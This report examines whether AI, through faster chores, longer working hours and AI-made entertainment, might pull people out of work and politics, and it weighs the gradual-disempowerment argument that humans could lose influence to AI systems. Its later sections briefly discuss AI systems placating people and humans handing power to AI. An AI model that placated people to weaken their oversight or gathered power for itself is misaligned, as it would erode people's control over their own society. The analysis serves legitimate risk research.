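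Parents may not see the $2 as a loss if they enjoy having their son at home. Or they may be paying because they can't bring themselves to turn him out, in which case his leisure costs them money and may delay their retirement. Less tax is lost if someone else takes the job he refused, which is likely when many people are looking for work. When workers are scarce, the job may stay empty, and then other taxpayers must pay more or accept worse public services.

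These harms increase with the number of people who withdraw. It would take many men at home, such as a million, to affect a government's budget noticeably. In Rachel's model, slower economic growth is another of these harms.

### Better off with less influence

Even if researchers could measure all these drawbacks, they would learn only whether people were better off, not how much power they had. People have power if they can get a different outcome when they want one, and even exhausted, unhappy dockworkers have it if a strike would close the port. Well-being can also rise while influence falls. Commercial television raised life satisfaction in West Germany and lowered turnout in local elections in Norway, and it could have both effects in the same town.

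Suppose a town has a budget of $10 million. Its workers pay $8 million through taxes on their wages, and a large company that runs almost entirely on AI pays the other $2 million. Entertainment then becomes so good that every worker cuts back from five days a week to three. Each values the two extra free days more than the lost pay, even after accounting for the later effects on their career. Their wage taxes fall to $4.8 million. The company offers to make up the difference, and the schools and buses run as before.

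A year later, the company asks to build on the public park. The council could have refused when the company paid a fifth of the budget, but the company now pays more than half and could leave, so the council agrees. The residents are sorry to lose the park, but none of them would go back to a five-day week to save it, and one person's extra taxes would not have saved it. If surveyed now, they would truthfully say that they are happier than before entertainment improved.

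## What AI has done so far to leisure and working time

The workers in that imaginary town cut their hours because entertainment had improved, but generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or video on request) has so far affected people's time mainly by speeding up their chores and jobs. A large study of its effects at home finds much more leisure, while a study of its effects at work finds longer hours.

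### Faster chores and more leisure browsing

*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) estimates how browsing on home computers changed between 2022 and 2024 in households that started using ChatGPT, which came out on November 30, 2022. The study uses browsing records from more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. The households let Comscore, a media measurement company, track their browsing in return for benefits such as free software.

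Researchers used an AI model to sort 160,000 websites by purpose. Productive sites include those for shopping, studying, job hunting, health care and civic activities, while leisure sites include Facebook, Instagram and Twitch. YouTube is in a third, mixed category, but in 2021 it took up more browsing time than all the leisure sites combined, excluding adult sites.

Households that took up ChatGPT spent an estimated 4.5 times as long on leisure sites as they otherwise would have (an increase of 151 log points). The leisure share of their browsing rose by 31 percentage points. Time on productive sites, including ChatGPT itself, did not change significantly.

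Someone who has just lost a job may start using ChatGPT to write cover letters and also have more time for Instagram, without one causing the other. To address this problem, Blank and colleagues used each household's browsing habits in 2021 as an instrument for ChatGPT adoption. A household that spent many hours on Wikipedia and the study site Quizlet, which ChatGPT can largely replace, had more reason to adopt it than one that mostly checked Facebook and the weather. The researchers compared households in the same metropolitan area with similar incomes, ages and interests.

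Households whose habits overlapped one standard deviation more with ChatGPT's abilities were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used it by 2024, and their leisure browsing grew by about 4 percent more. The calculation attributes all of this extra leisure to the extra ChatGPT users. Dividing the logarithmic effect on leisure by the effect on adoption gives 1.51, which corresponds to a factor of about 4.5 (*e*^1.51).

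Dividing by such a small number makes the result imprecise. The true multiple could be anywhere from 1.1 to about 18, based on the standard error. The estimate also applies only to households that adopted ChatGPT because of their earlier habits, and they may have responded more strongly than a typical user.

Another possible explanation is that students finished school, since many of the sites that overlap most with ChatGPT are for schoolwork. A teenager who did homework online in 2021 might have left school by 2024 and turned to games. Blank and colleagues accounted for how much households browsed different kinds of sites, and found no sign of diverging trends in the year before ChatGPT's release. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because students leave school at different times.

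### Where the extra time came from

Blank and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT made online chores faster and that people spent the time they saved on leisure. In the half-hours when people used ChatGPT, they spent 80 percent of their browsing time on productive sites, compared with about 55 percent for similar people who never used it. After people adopted ChatGPT, search engines' share of their browsing fell by 18 percentage points, while gaming sites' share rose by 10. Better games probably don't explain the increase in gaming, because ChatGPT could do little at the time to make games more enjoyable.

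Leisure browsing rose but time on productive sites did not fall, and total browsing rose to an estimated 3.5 times its previous level. The additional hours must have come from something Comscore did not record, such as television, sleep, paid work or time on a phone. A person who switched from looking at Instagram on a phone to looking at it on a laptop would appear in Comscore's data to have gained leisure. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Blank and colleagues discourage readers from drawing conclusions about how people spend their unpaid time overall.

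The case that chores got faster therefore depends on a model that Blank and colleagues adapted from the time-diary research on young men. People browse more in rainy periods, and each 1 percent of extra browsing time goes with 1.37 percent more leisure browsing and 0.93 percent more productive browsing. By that pattern, a 4.5-fold rise in leisure browsing should have come with 2.8 times as much productive browsing. Productive browsing hardly rose, and Blank and colleagues attribute the difference to a gain in efficiency, which they estimate at between 76 and 176 percent.

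Those percentages are hard to interpret because they are scaled down by a factor that depends on how quickly people tire of productive tasks. Solving the model's equation for the speed of the tasks gives at least a 23-fold gain under every set of assumptions in the paper's calculations, which would cut an hour of chores to less than three minutes. ChatGPT may well save that much time when someone looks up how to fix a dripping tap, but surely not in the average hour of shopping, studying and filling in forms. The most likely explanation is that leisure browsing rose by much less than 4.5-fold.

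### Why faster chores are different from better games

Even a large rise in leisure would not show that people were withdrawing from work, because the extra time could come from faster chores. Improving a leisure luxury raises the reservation wage, but faster chores usually lower it, since another free hour is worth less to someone who already has more free time.

Suppose a woman works 40 hours a week, spends 20 on chores and has 52 hours of free time. If ChatGPT cuts her chores to 16 hours, she gains four free hours. She may spend them all on Instagram, or she may accept a Saturday shift she used to turn down. British mothers seem to have worked more when digital television made children easier to look after.

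How people use the extra time could still affect their later prospects. *AI's big productivity boost?*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, quotes Blank's "glass-half-empty view" that people do not seem to spend their additional free time learning new skills. This would matter most for low-paid workers, but they have been slower to adopt ChatGPT. By the end of 2024, 20 percent of high-income households in the study had used it on a home computer, compared with 13 percent of low-income ones.

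News sites' share of browsing fell by about 4 percentage points after users adopted ChatGPT. Voter turnout has tended to fall where entertainment displaced political news, so this drop could be a warning sign. But total browsing grew, so users may not have spent less time on news, and some probably asked ChatGPT about events they would once have read about elsewhere. The study did not measure political knowledge or voting.

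### Longer hours in jobs exposed to AI

AI seems to save people time at home, but American time diaries link it to longer hours at work. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared diaries from 2022 and 2023 for people in occupations where ChatGPT can help with many tasks and people in occupations where it can help with few. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure to ChatGPT was associated with a relative increase of 3.75 hours of work a week and a decrease of 3.85 hours of leisure. The researchers excluded the technology industry because they wanted to study people who use AI, not those who build it.

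They also examined diaries from 2004 to 2023, measuring each occupation's exposure by how closely its tasks matched new AI patents. The same increase in exposure was associated with 2.25 more hours of work a week, or 1.15 more when they compared each occupation only with itself over time.

The increase after ChatGPT's release is too large for ChatGPT to be the main cause. Even in the third quarter of 2024, only 28 percent of employed Americans had used generative AI for work in the past week, according to the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog. If an exposed occupation had 30 more users per 100 workers than a less exposed one in 2023, each of those additional users would have had to work 12.5 extra hours a week to produce an average increase of 3.75 hours. Something else, such as changes in remote work after the pandemic, probably lengthened office workers' hours that year. The smaller long-run estimates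 are more believable, although occupations exposed to AI patents may also have changed in other ways over two decades.

### How AI can lengthen the working day

Jiang and colleagues explain the longer hours with a model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which an employer sees what a worker produces but not how hard she tries. Output also depends on luck. The employer pays a fixed sum plus a share *β* of what she produces. A larger share encourages her to work harder but exposes her to more risk, for which the employer has to compensate her. In the simplest version of the model, the best choice is

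*β* = *p*²/(*p*² + *k*),

where *p* is how much a unit of effort produces. The term *k* is larger when luck affects output more, when the worker dislikes risk more, or when extra effort becomes tiring more quickly. Her effort is proportional to *β* times *p*.

Suppose *p* and *k* both equal 1, so the worker receives half of what she produces. If AI makes her effort 10 percent more productive, her share rises to 55 percent and her effort rises by 20 percent. If AI instead helps the employer distinguish effort from luck, which halves *k*, her share rises to two thirds and her effort rises by a third. Jiang and colleagues treat hours of work as a measure of effort, so in both cases she works longer hours.

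A third influence on hours is how much of the gain the worker keeps. If higher productivity makes her much better off, the income effect leads her to take more free time. If most of the gain goes to shareholders, or to customers as lower prices, she has a reason to work more but little extra wealth to spend on leisure.

The diaries fit each part of this argument. People worked the longest hours in occupations where AI mostly complements their work instead of replacing it, and those occupations also paid more. To study monitoring, Jiang and colleagues looked at jobs that people could do from home when the pandemic began. For the same increase in exposure, employees whose work was easier for AI to monitor worked an additional 2.2 hours a week. Self-employed people, who have no employer to monitor them, showed no such increase.

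Bargaining power seems to have mattered too. Where employers had the most trouble keeping staff, the increase in hours associated with AI was 2.9 hours smaller, a difference about as large as the average increase across all workers. Workers with good alternatives may have taken some of the gain as free time. But employers who struggle to keep staff may also avoid demanding longer hours for other reasons, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison with the self-employed.

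### What longer hours imply for the race

If AI raises the reward for an hour of work, entertainment has to improve more before people prefer it to working. Workers whose jobs AI complements therefore seem unlikely to withdraw from work soon. Jiang and colleagues found the increase in hours only in occupations where people had typically worked less than 45 hours a week.

Monitoring can also deter people from taking a job in the first place. A young man living with his parents may turn down a warehouse job if software will time his every movement, even if the pay hasn't changed. Reviews on the employment website Glassdoor suggest that AI has made some jobs slightly less pleasant. The same increase in AI exposure was associated with 9 percent more complaints about surveillance, although overall ratings fell by less than 1 percent.

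The diaries in this study cannot show whether closer monitoring keeps people out of work. Jiang and colleagues needed to know each person's occupation, so they had to leave out anyone who had been jobless too long to have one, the group most relevant to the question of withdrawal from work.

Longer hours also do not mean that workers have gained influence, since people can work more while losing the ability to refuse. Hours rose most where employees had the fewest alternative employers.

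Most of the lost leisure was time spent away from screens, such as relaxing, socializing and travel. Screen time hardly changed. People in occupations more exposed to AI spent slightly more time on civic activities, including volunteering and going to church. This is some evidence that AI at work has not so far drawn people away from community life, but the study does not cover AI-made entertainment.

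### Free time during working hours

Some workers take the time AI saves them as leisure while still at work. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. More than half had used generative AI for their jobs, and 37 percent had used it in the past week. Those recent users estimated that it had cut their working time by 3.8 percent, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Across all the workers surveyed, including those who did not use it, the average reduction was 1.4 percent.

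Suh and Oh also asked how much work people completed compared with before they used AI. Workers who saved more time did not produce more (the correlation was 0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly took the saved time as leisure on the job, but workers may have spent some of it doing the same tasks more carefully, which would not raise the amount of work completed. The survey also relies on people's estimates of how long their tasks used to take. About half of recent users reported saving almost no time.

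American workers report savings of a similar size. Generative AI saved 2.2 percent of all working hours in the first quarter of 2026, or about 53 minutes in a 40-hour week, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, a data series based on a national survey. The figure was 1.6 percent a year earlier. The economist Anders Humlum, quoted in Futurism, found much smaller savings across a broad range of occupations than in tasks such as writing code.

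These savings don't necessarily conflict with the longer hours in the American diaries. A clerk who finishes a report early and reads about football at her desk would probably still tell an interviewer that she worked all afternoon. Her paid hours and her taxes have not changed.

Her employer may not let this continue. If AI monitoring shows that a report now takes two hours instead of three, the employer can ask for more reports or hire fewer clerks. Suh and Oh expect that companies will have to change their incentives before the time saved becomes extra output. Leisure on the job may therefore last only until managers learn how quickly people can work.

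### AI-made video loses its audience

None of these studies shows what happens when AI makes entertainment better. The best-known attempt to build a social feed of AI-made video, OpenAI's Sora app, lasted less than seven months. OpenAI released the app, which let people create videos by describing them, alongside a new video model on September 30, 2025. According to a notice at the top of OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), the product has been unavailable since April 26, 2026.

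OpenAI's video app Sora reached first place in Apple's app store before it closed. *上线只活了180天，AI应用层的泡沫被戳破了*, an article on failed AI apps by the Chinese technology news outlet 腾讯科技, reports that Sora's downloads kept falling while it used enormous amounts of computing power. The Korean news report *오픈AI 소라 문 닫았다* (송, 2026) likewise lists high running costs and difficulty keeping users as the reasons for the closure. Many people evidently wanted to try AI-made video, but far fewer kept using it.

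Sora's competitors were already very good at holding attention. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, became "addicted" to TikTok while researching it for Sora and once scrolled for three hours on a Saturday. TikTok's software chooses what each person sees from videos that other people have made. A feed of AI-made videos makes a free hour more valuable only if it is better than that selection, not just better than ordinary television.

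OpenAI closed Sora partly because it evidently thought its scarce computing power was worth more elsewhere. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* describes the closure as part of a wider cut to projects that needed many servers, and notes that Google and the AI company xAI continued to develop AI video. While computing power remains scarce, AI-made entertainment has to compete for it with AI that people use at work, which could slow the improvement of entertainment relative to work. Cheaper computing would weaken this constraint.

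AI may also improve entertainment by helping people make it. People use CapCut, a video editor with more than 800 million monthly users, to remove backgrounds, add captions and create effects with AI. Viewers may not know that the creators used AI. If AI mainly helps people make more and better videos, its effect on leisure will appear in the hours people spend on existing platforms, and researchers will find it hard to separate from the effects of other improvements.

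Total spending on AI apps is also a poor measure of AI-made entertainment. The Chinese article cites figures from the research company Sensor Tower that show people downloaded generative AI apps 3.8 billion times in 2025, twice as often as the year before, and spent more than $5 billion in them. But those figures include general assistants such as ChatGPT, which people use for work and study as well as for fun.

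### A companion service with many users and too little income

Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, attracted a large audience but could not afford to serve it. State attorneys general claimed that the company held chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors (cited in Harrison Dupré 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). The number of accounts does not measure how many people still used the service, or for how long each day. Many young users treated its chatbots as friends, therapists or romantic partners.

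Character.ai filed for bankruptcy protection on October 12, 2026. In a statement to users, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that several families had sued because their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the service. According to Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026), the company stated in court filings that its business would have been unsustainable even without its legal problems.

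Character.AI's bankruptcy filings, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), described the company as an "AI entertainment platform" with a large and engaged user base, in a field that had "proven to be costly to develop and grow". Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), which the company released on December 2, 2026, reported that a buyer had bid just over $32 million for the service and that Disney would pay $20 million, mainly for a license to some of Character.AI's technology and other intellectual property. The larger bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). That is a little over a dollar for each of the service's 21 million accounts.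 The lawsuits probably lowered the price, so it is a poor measure of what users thought the service was worth.

The company's difficulties suggest that older models of free entertainment don't fully apply to AI. In Rachel's model, an extra viewer costs nothing to serve, but a chatbot has to compute a new reply to every message. If computing the replies costs five cents per hour of chat, ten million people who each chat for an hour a day cost the company $500,000 a day.

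Advertising or subscriptions could cover that cost, and it would fall if computing became cheaper. AI-made videos that many people watch also fit Rachel's model better than chatbots do, since the company pays only once to make each one. AI entertainment that responds to one person is more expensive, and people may also tire of it most slowly.

The lawsuits concern some of the worst harms a companion chatbot could do, but they can't show how chatbots change an average user's day. A chatbot might replace evenings with friends, or it might fill hours the person would have spent alone watching television, and these would affect community life very differently. Even a chatbot that makes someone less lonely could make them less likely to join a club.

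### No link yet to less work or civic activity

No study so far appears to link AI-made entertainment to fewer hours of paid work or less civic activity. The three studies of AI and time use measured different things.

| Study | Period | Paid work | Leisure | Civic activity | AI-made entertainment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank and colleagues | 2021–24 | Not observed | Browsing on home computers | Grouped with other productive browsing | Not measured separately |
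| Jiang and colleagues | 2004–23 | Time diaries | Time diaries | Time diaries | Not observed |
| Suh and Oh | 2025 | Workers' own estimates | Inferred, on the job only | Not observed | Not observed |

The data also end too early to show much. The American diaries in Jiang and colleagues' study end in 2023, and the browsing records end in 2024, before the Sora app existed. Better games and computers reduced young men's working time by an estimated 50 minutes a week over a decade, though researchers still disagree about whether that effect is real. An AI service would probably have to keep a large audience for several years before an effect of that size could appear in the diaries.

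## Whether withdrawal from work and politics would disempower people

Even if AI-made entertainment one day draws people out of work, they will lose power only if their power depends on working. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that much of it does. Their position paper, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared at the machine learning conference ICML and is the usual starting point for debate about gradual disempowerment.

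### Why institutions serve people

In their view, economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well partly because none of them could run without people. Companies and governments need workers, taxpayers, customers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Songs, customs and political ideas spread only if people make them and pass them on. As AI takes over these roles, companies and governments face fewer and fewer consequences for neglecting what people want.

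A loss in one area makes losses in the others more likely. Suppose companies that run on AI pay most of a country's taxes. They can then press for laws that suit them. If AI also produces most of what people read and watch, voters may come to think that AI makes better decisions than people do. In an online discussion that opens with Kulveit's *Also very rough response*, a co-author called this last step the most worrying, because people would then want to hand over power as fast as possible.

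Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people may live better than they do now but have less and less say over where society is going. In the absolute kind, they can no longer protect even their basic interests, such as having enough to eat. Citizens who play games all day at public expense would be relatively disempowered. Their disempowerment would become absolute only if something else went wrong, for example if whoever controlled food and energy cut off their supply.

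Entertainment plays a small part in their argument. They worry that AI-made culture could exploit people's psychological weaknesses, but they attribute the economic loss mainly to AI doing the work. BlueDot's *gradual disempowerment summary* opens with a visitor to 2040 who finds entertainment "personalised to every whim" but has no job and no power to change anything. In that story, unlike in the leisure route, people turn to entertainment only after AI has taken their jobs.

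### If AI takes the jobs anyway

Suppose employers want 40 hours of work a week from each person, and AI cuts that to 4. If better entertainment also cuts the hours people are willing to work from 40 to 20, they will still work 4, because that is all employers offer. So when AI replaces most labor, better leisure adds almost nothing to the economic loss.

Withdrawal could still make people less likely to resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in the gradual scenarios he examines, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, each loss leads to further losses and people do not resist. He points to the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, the farm laborers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and the Hollywood writers who demanded rules on AI in 2023. People also tend to resist when they feel someone is restricting their freedom,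 a response psychologists call reactance.

One possible answer to Jedlička is that people who would rather play a game than work may not feel that anyone has taken anything from them. Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues do expect AI systems to placate people, and they compare the extreme outcome to "cattle in an industrial farm". But there is little evidence that entertainment can pacify people who have lost their livelihoods. In surveys, East Germans who watched Western television were more content with the regime, but many of them still helped to bring it down.

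A recent survey also gives some reason to expect political resistance. For *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind. He grouped workers by what they most valued in their jobs. About a quarter cared mainly about pay and benefits, and 79 percent of these said they would turn to leisure or travel if they could no longer do their job but had a guaranteed income. This group was also the most pessimistic about AI's effect on politics, the most supportive of redistribution and the most eager to dismantle existing political institutions. The people most inclined to choose leisure are therefore among the least contented now, although a guaranteed income might change that.

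By contrast, workers who valued their jobs for purpose, companionship or status became much more pessimistic about politics if they expected AI to harm jobs in their own industry. Many of them would lose something that a monthly payment or a better game would not replace.

### If human work stays valuable

AI might instead make workers more productive without replacing most of them. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models an economy in which AI takes over some tasks but complements labor overall, so better AI raises wages. Entertainment then has to improve faster to draw people away from work. But people may still work fewer hours as they grow richer, as Dana's example showed. In that case they will also have more savings, so they can more easily afford to strike.

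Some workers may leave their jobs before AI can replace them. In Jacobs's survey, people who thought AI was more likely to automate their job would give it up for a smaller guaranteed income. The income they would accept was lower by 2 to 4 percentage points of their salary for each standard deviation of perceived threat. Jacobs cautions that he can't tell which causes which, and gloomy people may expect less from both their job and AI. But a translator who expects to be obsolete in five years has less reason to put up with a dull job for a promotion, and may value an evening's entertainment more by comparison.

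Withdrawing from work early may be a mistake. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people lose control of their own decisions when they use AI, argues that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. A man who stopped working at 24 and wants a job at 30 would then face rivals with six years' practice at using AI, and employers who still need people might hire those rivals instead.

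### Scarcer workers and faster automation

The two cases are connected, because people who withdraw from valuable work give employers a reason to automate it. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) provides a model for tracing the steps. In the model, machines can do some tasks and people can do all of them. If there are enough machines per worker, labor is scarce, so people do only the tasks that machines cannot and earn more than a machine does. As automation advances, it takes more machines per worker to make labor scarce. Below that threshold, people do some of the same tasks as machines and earn no more than machines do.

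Suppose an economy has 12 machines per worker, and labor is scarce above a threshold of 10, so wages are high. If a fifth of the workers then stay home to enjoy better entertainment, the ratio rises to 15 and wages rise further. Employers now save more by automating a task, so they invest in machines that can do more. If this raises the threshold to 16, labor is no longer scarce and wages fall to what a machine earns. By leaving, the workers who stayed home have made it harder for themselves to return and have lowered the pay of those who kept working.

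Korinek and Suh do not make automation respond to wages in this part of their model, so the claim that it does needs separate evidence. Some comes from aging societies. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* cites research that suggests a country's age structure strongly affects how quickly firms replace workers with machines. Employers who can't find workers would probably respond in much the same way whether people had retired or had quit to spend more time on leisure.

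Andrew Kortina and Namrata Patel expect the same response in their essay on young men's declining participation in work. They argue that once a man has covered his basic needs and his internet bill, extra pay does little for him unless it can lift him into the top fifth of earners, where spending buys status. Employers therefore can't attract him by offering more. They concede that technology is "far more likely" to make up for the lost work than any policy that brings him back.

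The effect so far must be tiny. Men in their twenties do perhaps a tenth of all paid work, so a 2.2 percent fall in their hours makes labor about 0.2 percent scarcer. Population aging has a far larger effect. Automation also lowers costs, which can increase demand for workers in the tasks that remain, so wages need not fall even if employers respond by automating heavily.

### How long it would take to halve working hours

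The time-diary estimates for young men give a rough idea of the speed. With a labor supply elasticity of 0.86,

hours after / hours before = *x*^(−0.86),

where *x* is the factor by which the marginal value of leisure rises relative to the wage. Hours halve when *x* is 2^(1/0.86), or about 2.2. Aguiar and colleagues estimate that better games and computers raised the value of young men's free time by 2.5 percent in a decade. If wages stay flat and nothing else changes, it would take about 320 years at that pace to reach 2.2. At ten times the pace, it would take about 32 years.

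The table shows how much this depends on the assumptions.

| Assumption | Rise needed in the value of a free hour | Years at 2.5% a decade | Years at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of 0.86 | 2.2-fold | 320 | 32 |
| Elasticity of 1.1 | 1.9-fold | 250 | 25 |
| Elasticity of 0.54, with nobody leaving work entirely | 3.6-fold | 510 | 51 |
| Elasticity of 0.86, but each 1% loss of income makes a dollar worth 1% more | 4.5-fold | 600 | 60 |

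The 1.1 adds two higher estimates that Aguiar and colleagues cite, 0.7 for hours among people with jobs and about 0.4 for whether people work at all. The last row applies to someone who lives on wages alone, while a man whose parents feed him is closer to the first row.

For the workforce as a whole, 320 years is probably much too short. Better games and computers improved the free time of women and older men much less. The formula also assumes that people keep responding as strongly after many have left. The first to quit are those who were almost indifferent between working and staying at home, and the rest are harder to draw away from work. In Jacobs's survey, a fifth of workers said they would keep their job even if they were paid 120 percent of their salary to leave. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Google DeepMind, reports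 that the vast majority of lottery winners also keep working.

Public policy could change how many people are close to quitting. The typical worker who cared mainly about pay told Jacobs that 70 percent of his salary would be enough to make him leave. If a government introduced a basic income of about 60 percent of typical pay, many people would be close enough to quitting that a somewhat better game could lead them to do it. Better entertainment and a generous basic income could therefore have a much larger effect together than either would alone.

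The extrapolation may also be too slow. Young men spent only 7.8 percent of their free time on computers, and an improvement matters more if people spend more time on the thing that improves. If computers took up 40 percent of free time, about five times as much, the same improvement would probably have a larger effect, but less than five times as large. This is because *β*, which measures how readily people put extra free time into a pastime, must average 1 across all pastimes. At a 40 percent share, a *β* of 2.5 would mean that all extra free time went to computers. With a more plausible *β* of 1.5, the effect would be about twice as large as now, and hours would halve in roughly 160 years. If computers took up all free time, *β* would be 1 and the effect would be close to today's.

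Habit could also shorten the time. In the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues, it roughly doubled the long-run effect of self-control problems, and a doubling here would again cut 320 years to 160. Personalization might matter more than either, because a game that keeps adapting to its player may not become boring as ordinary games do. Still, an hour of play would have to become as good as seven hours of the old version within ten years for the value of young men's free time to rise ten times as fast while they spend the same share of it on computers.

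A third of the 2,028 people surveyed by the UK's AI Security Institute had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the previous year, according to *AI as Entertainment* (2026). The paper also describes a five-week study that suggests people may be more motivated to use AI for entertainment than for productivity. Neither result shows how much AI has improved people's free time, so the tenfold pace remains a guess.

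Even if total working hours halved, people would lose less power if everyone worked a shorter week than if half of them stopped working and forgot how to do their jobs.

### Leaving by choice and coming back

On one view, people who give up work for entertainment are not disempowered, because they chose to stop and can apply for a job again next month, and being able to leave a bad job is a kind of power. Chan and colleagues find that people who stop working voluntarily usually fare much better than those who are forced out. Between 20 and 30 percent of retirees feel that they had to retire. These retirees report worse physical and mental health than the rest, even after researchers account for income and earlier health.

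Chan and colleagues also find that people who depend on someone else's money lose some of their freedom later. Women with their own income find it easier to leave an unhappy marriage. When couples divorce after age 50, women's standard of living falls by 45 percent on average and men's by 21 percent, largely because many of the women had given up paid work, perhaps gladly, to raise children.

The Gulf states are a society-wide example. In 2001, most of them employed more than 60 percent of their working citizens in the public sector, usually in well-paid jobs with light workloads. These citizens reported high well-being. They also came to expect so much that few would take an ordinary private job, which made it harder for governments to change policy when oil prices crashed in the 2010s. When people objected to subsidy cuts, the authorities often responded with more repression.

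But citizens of the Gulf states had few political rights to begin with, so oil money alone does not explain their weakness. Norway also has a great deal of oil, and its citizens still vote governments out of office. Dependence on the state seems most dangerous where people have no other way to influence it.

Whether people can return to work also affects whether their loss of influence counts as an existential risk. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) count such a loss as existential only if it is permanent and people have no realistic means of reversing it. Handing decisions to AI does not meet this standard if people can still take them back. A generation that gave up work and politics for games wouldn't meet it either, as long as employers still wanted to hire them and elections still took place.

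Tom Davidson argues in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* that the process would be slow enough for society to wait until the problem appears, which it could not do with a coup. People will then understand the problem better and have powerful AI to help solve it.

This is persuasive for the early stages of withdrawal, when a rise in wages might bring many people back, but less so if employers have since automated the jobs. Each person who stays at home may believe that he can return, and may be right as long as the others don't try to return at the same time. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, expects people to voluntarily give AI more and more power, even if every AI system obeys its user, and doubts that humanity would survive the result for long.

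### Votes and capital

People who stop working can still vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, uses this point to answer the worry about gradual disempowerment. It predicts that humans will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments will be able to redistribute money to those who lose their jobs.

The evidence on entertainment gives this objection some support. American television probably lowered midterm turnout by about 2 percentage points a decade, which did not come close to ending elections. Working less does not seem to make people less politically active. In a large American experiment, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that those who received the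 larger payment worked 1.3 to 1.4 fewer hours a week and were 2 percentage points less likely to take part in the labor market. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* found that they were just as active in politics as the others.

It is less certain whether governments will respond to votes alone. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a country that relies on AI profits with states that rely on oil, whose rulers have less reason to look after their citizens because they don't need to tax them. The paper exaggerates when it describes most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in "abject poverty". Their situation is closer to relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but have little political power.

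Davidson's main objection is that if AI does all the work and earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. He expects a few people to become extremely powerful while most lose out. He thinks that everyone losing power, even though AI does what its owners want, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Kulveit replied that ownership protects people only to the extent that the state enforces it. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king long ago stopped deciding how they spend the money. Another participant pointed out that British kings resisted losing their power. Charles I fought a civil war over it and was executed. Today's owners and presidents would presumably also resist if they saw that they were losing control.

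This dispute matters less for the leisure route than it may seem. A man who has played games since he was 22 probably owns no shares, so the income from capital goes to other people. One of Kulveit's co-authors noted that someone who loses his savings but can still earn a wage won't starve, while a pensioner who loses a pension might. Like the pensioner, a young man who has never worked has no wage to fall back on, and he hasn't earned a pension.

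The people who own the entertainment companies gain money and influence when others withdraw, so they have a strong reason not to withdraw themselves. Leisure on its own is therefore much more likely to concentrate power among a few people than to transfer it to AI. Those few could then hand control to AI, which would be worse, but their reasons for doing so would be unrelated to leisure.

### What people would do with the time

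People who no longer need a job might run the school board. Jacobs's survey suggests that many would like to do something similar. Among workers who most valued a sense of purpose, 57 percent said they would volunteer or care for others if they had a guaranteed income but could no longer do their job. So did 51 percent of those who most valued company. The people who gave this answer in these two groups alone make up about three in ten of all workers. Most of those who cared about status said they would look for another job or start a business.

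Such answers are a weak guide to behavior, and caring for a grandchild doesn't give anyone a say in how the town spends its money. In a later version of their study, Vivalt and colleagues conclude that people did not appear to replace the lost paid work with other productive activities. The extra money gave people more time, but by the end neither their civic engagement nor their well-being was noticeably higher.

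The people who leave work because entertainment has improved are also unlikely to be typical. Someone who quits to play a game would almost certainly rather play than go to a council meeting. If everyone worked shorter hours instead, people who want to volunteer would gain free time too. A town where all adults work three days a week might therefore have a much more active council than one where two fifths of adults have quit for screen entertainment and the rest work five days.

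### Earlier panics about entertainment

People have worried before that a new pastime would ruin society. The alarm about young men and video games in 2016 and 2017 faded, and most young men still have jobs. Television took up far more time than AI-made video does now, and Americans as a group did not stop working. This history is a good reason to expect modest effects.

The earlier worries had some basis, since television probably reduced turnout and village life on Java suffered. The damage stayed small partly because a way of life that stopped people from working could never spread very far. Its followers would run out of food or of neighbors willing to support them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this limit disappears once AI can do the work. Davidson agrees and calls this one of the best points in their paper.

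Davidson thinks that imitation would still provide a limit, because people captured by addictive content will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will copy those who flourish instead. Kulveit doubts that people's tastes are so independent of what they watch. He notes that anonymous accounts run by people with hardly any money can influence the opinions of some of the richest people in the world. Davidson answered that an idea that kept someone on his phone all day would not spread that way.

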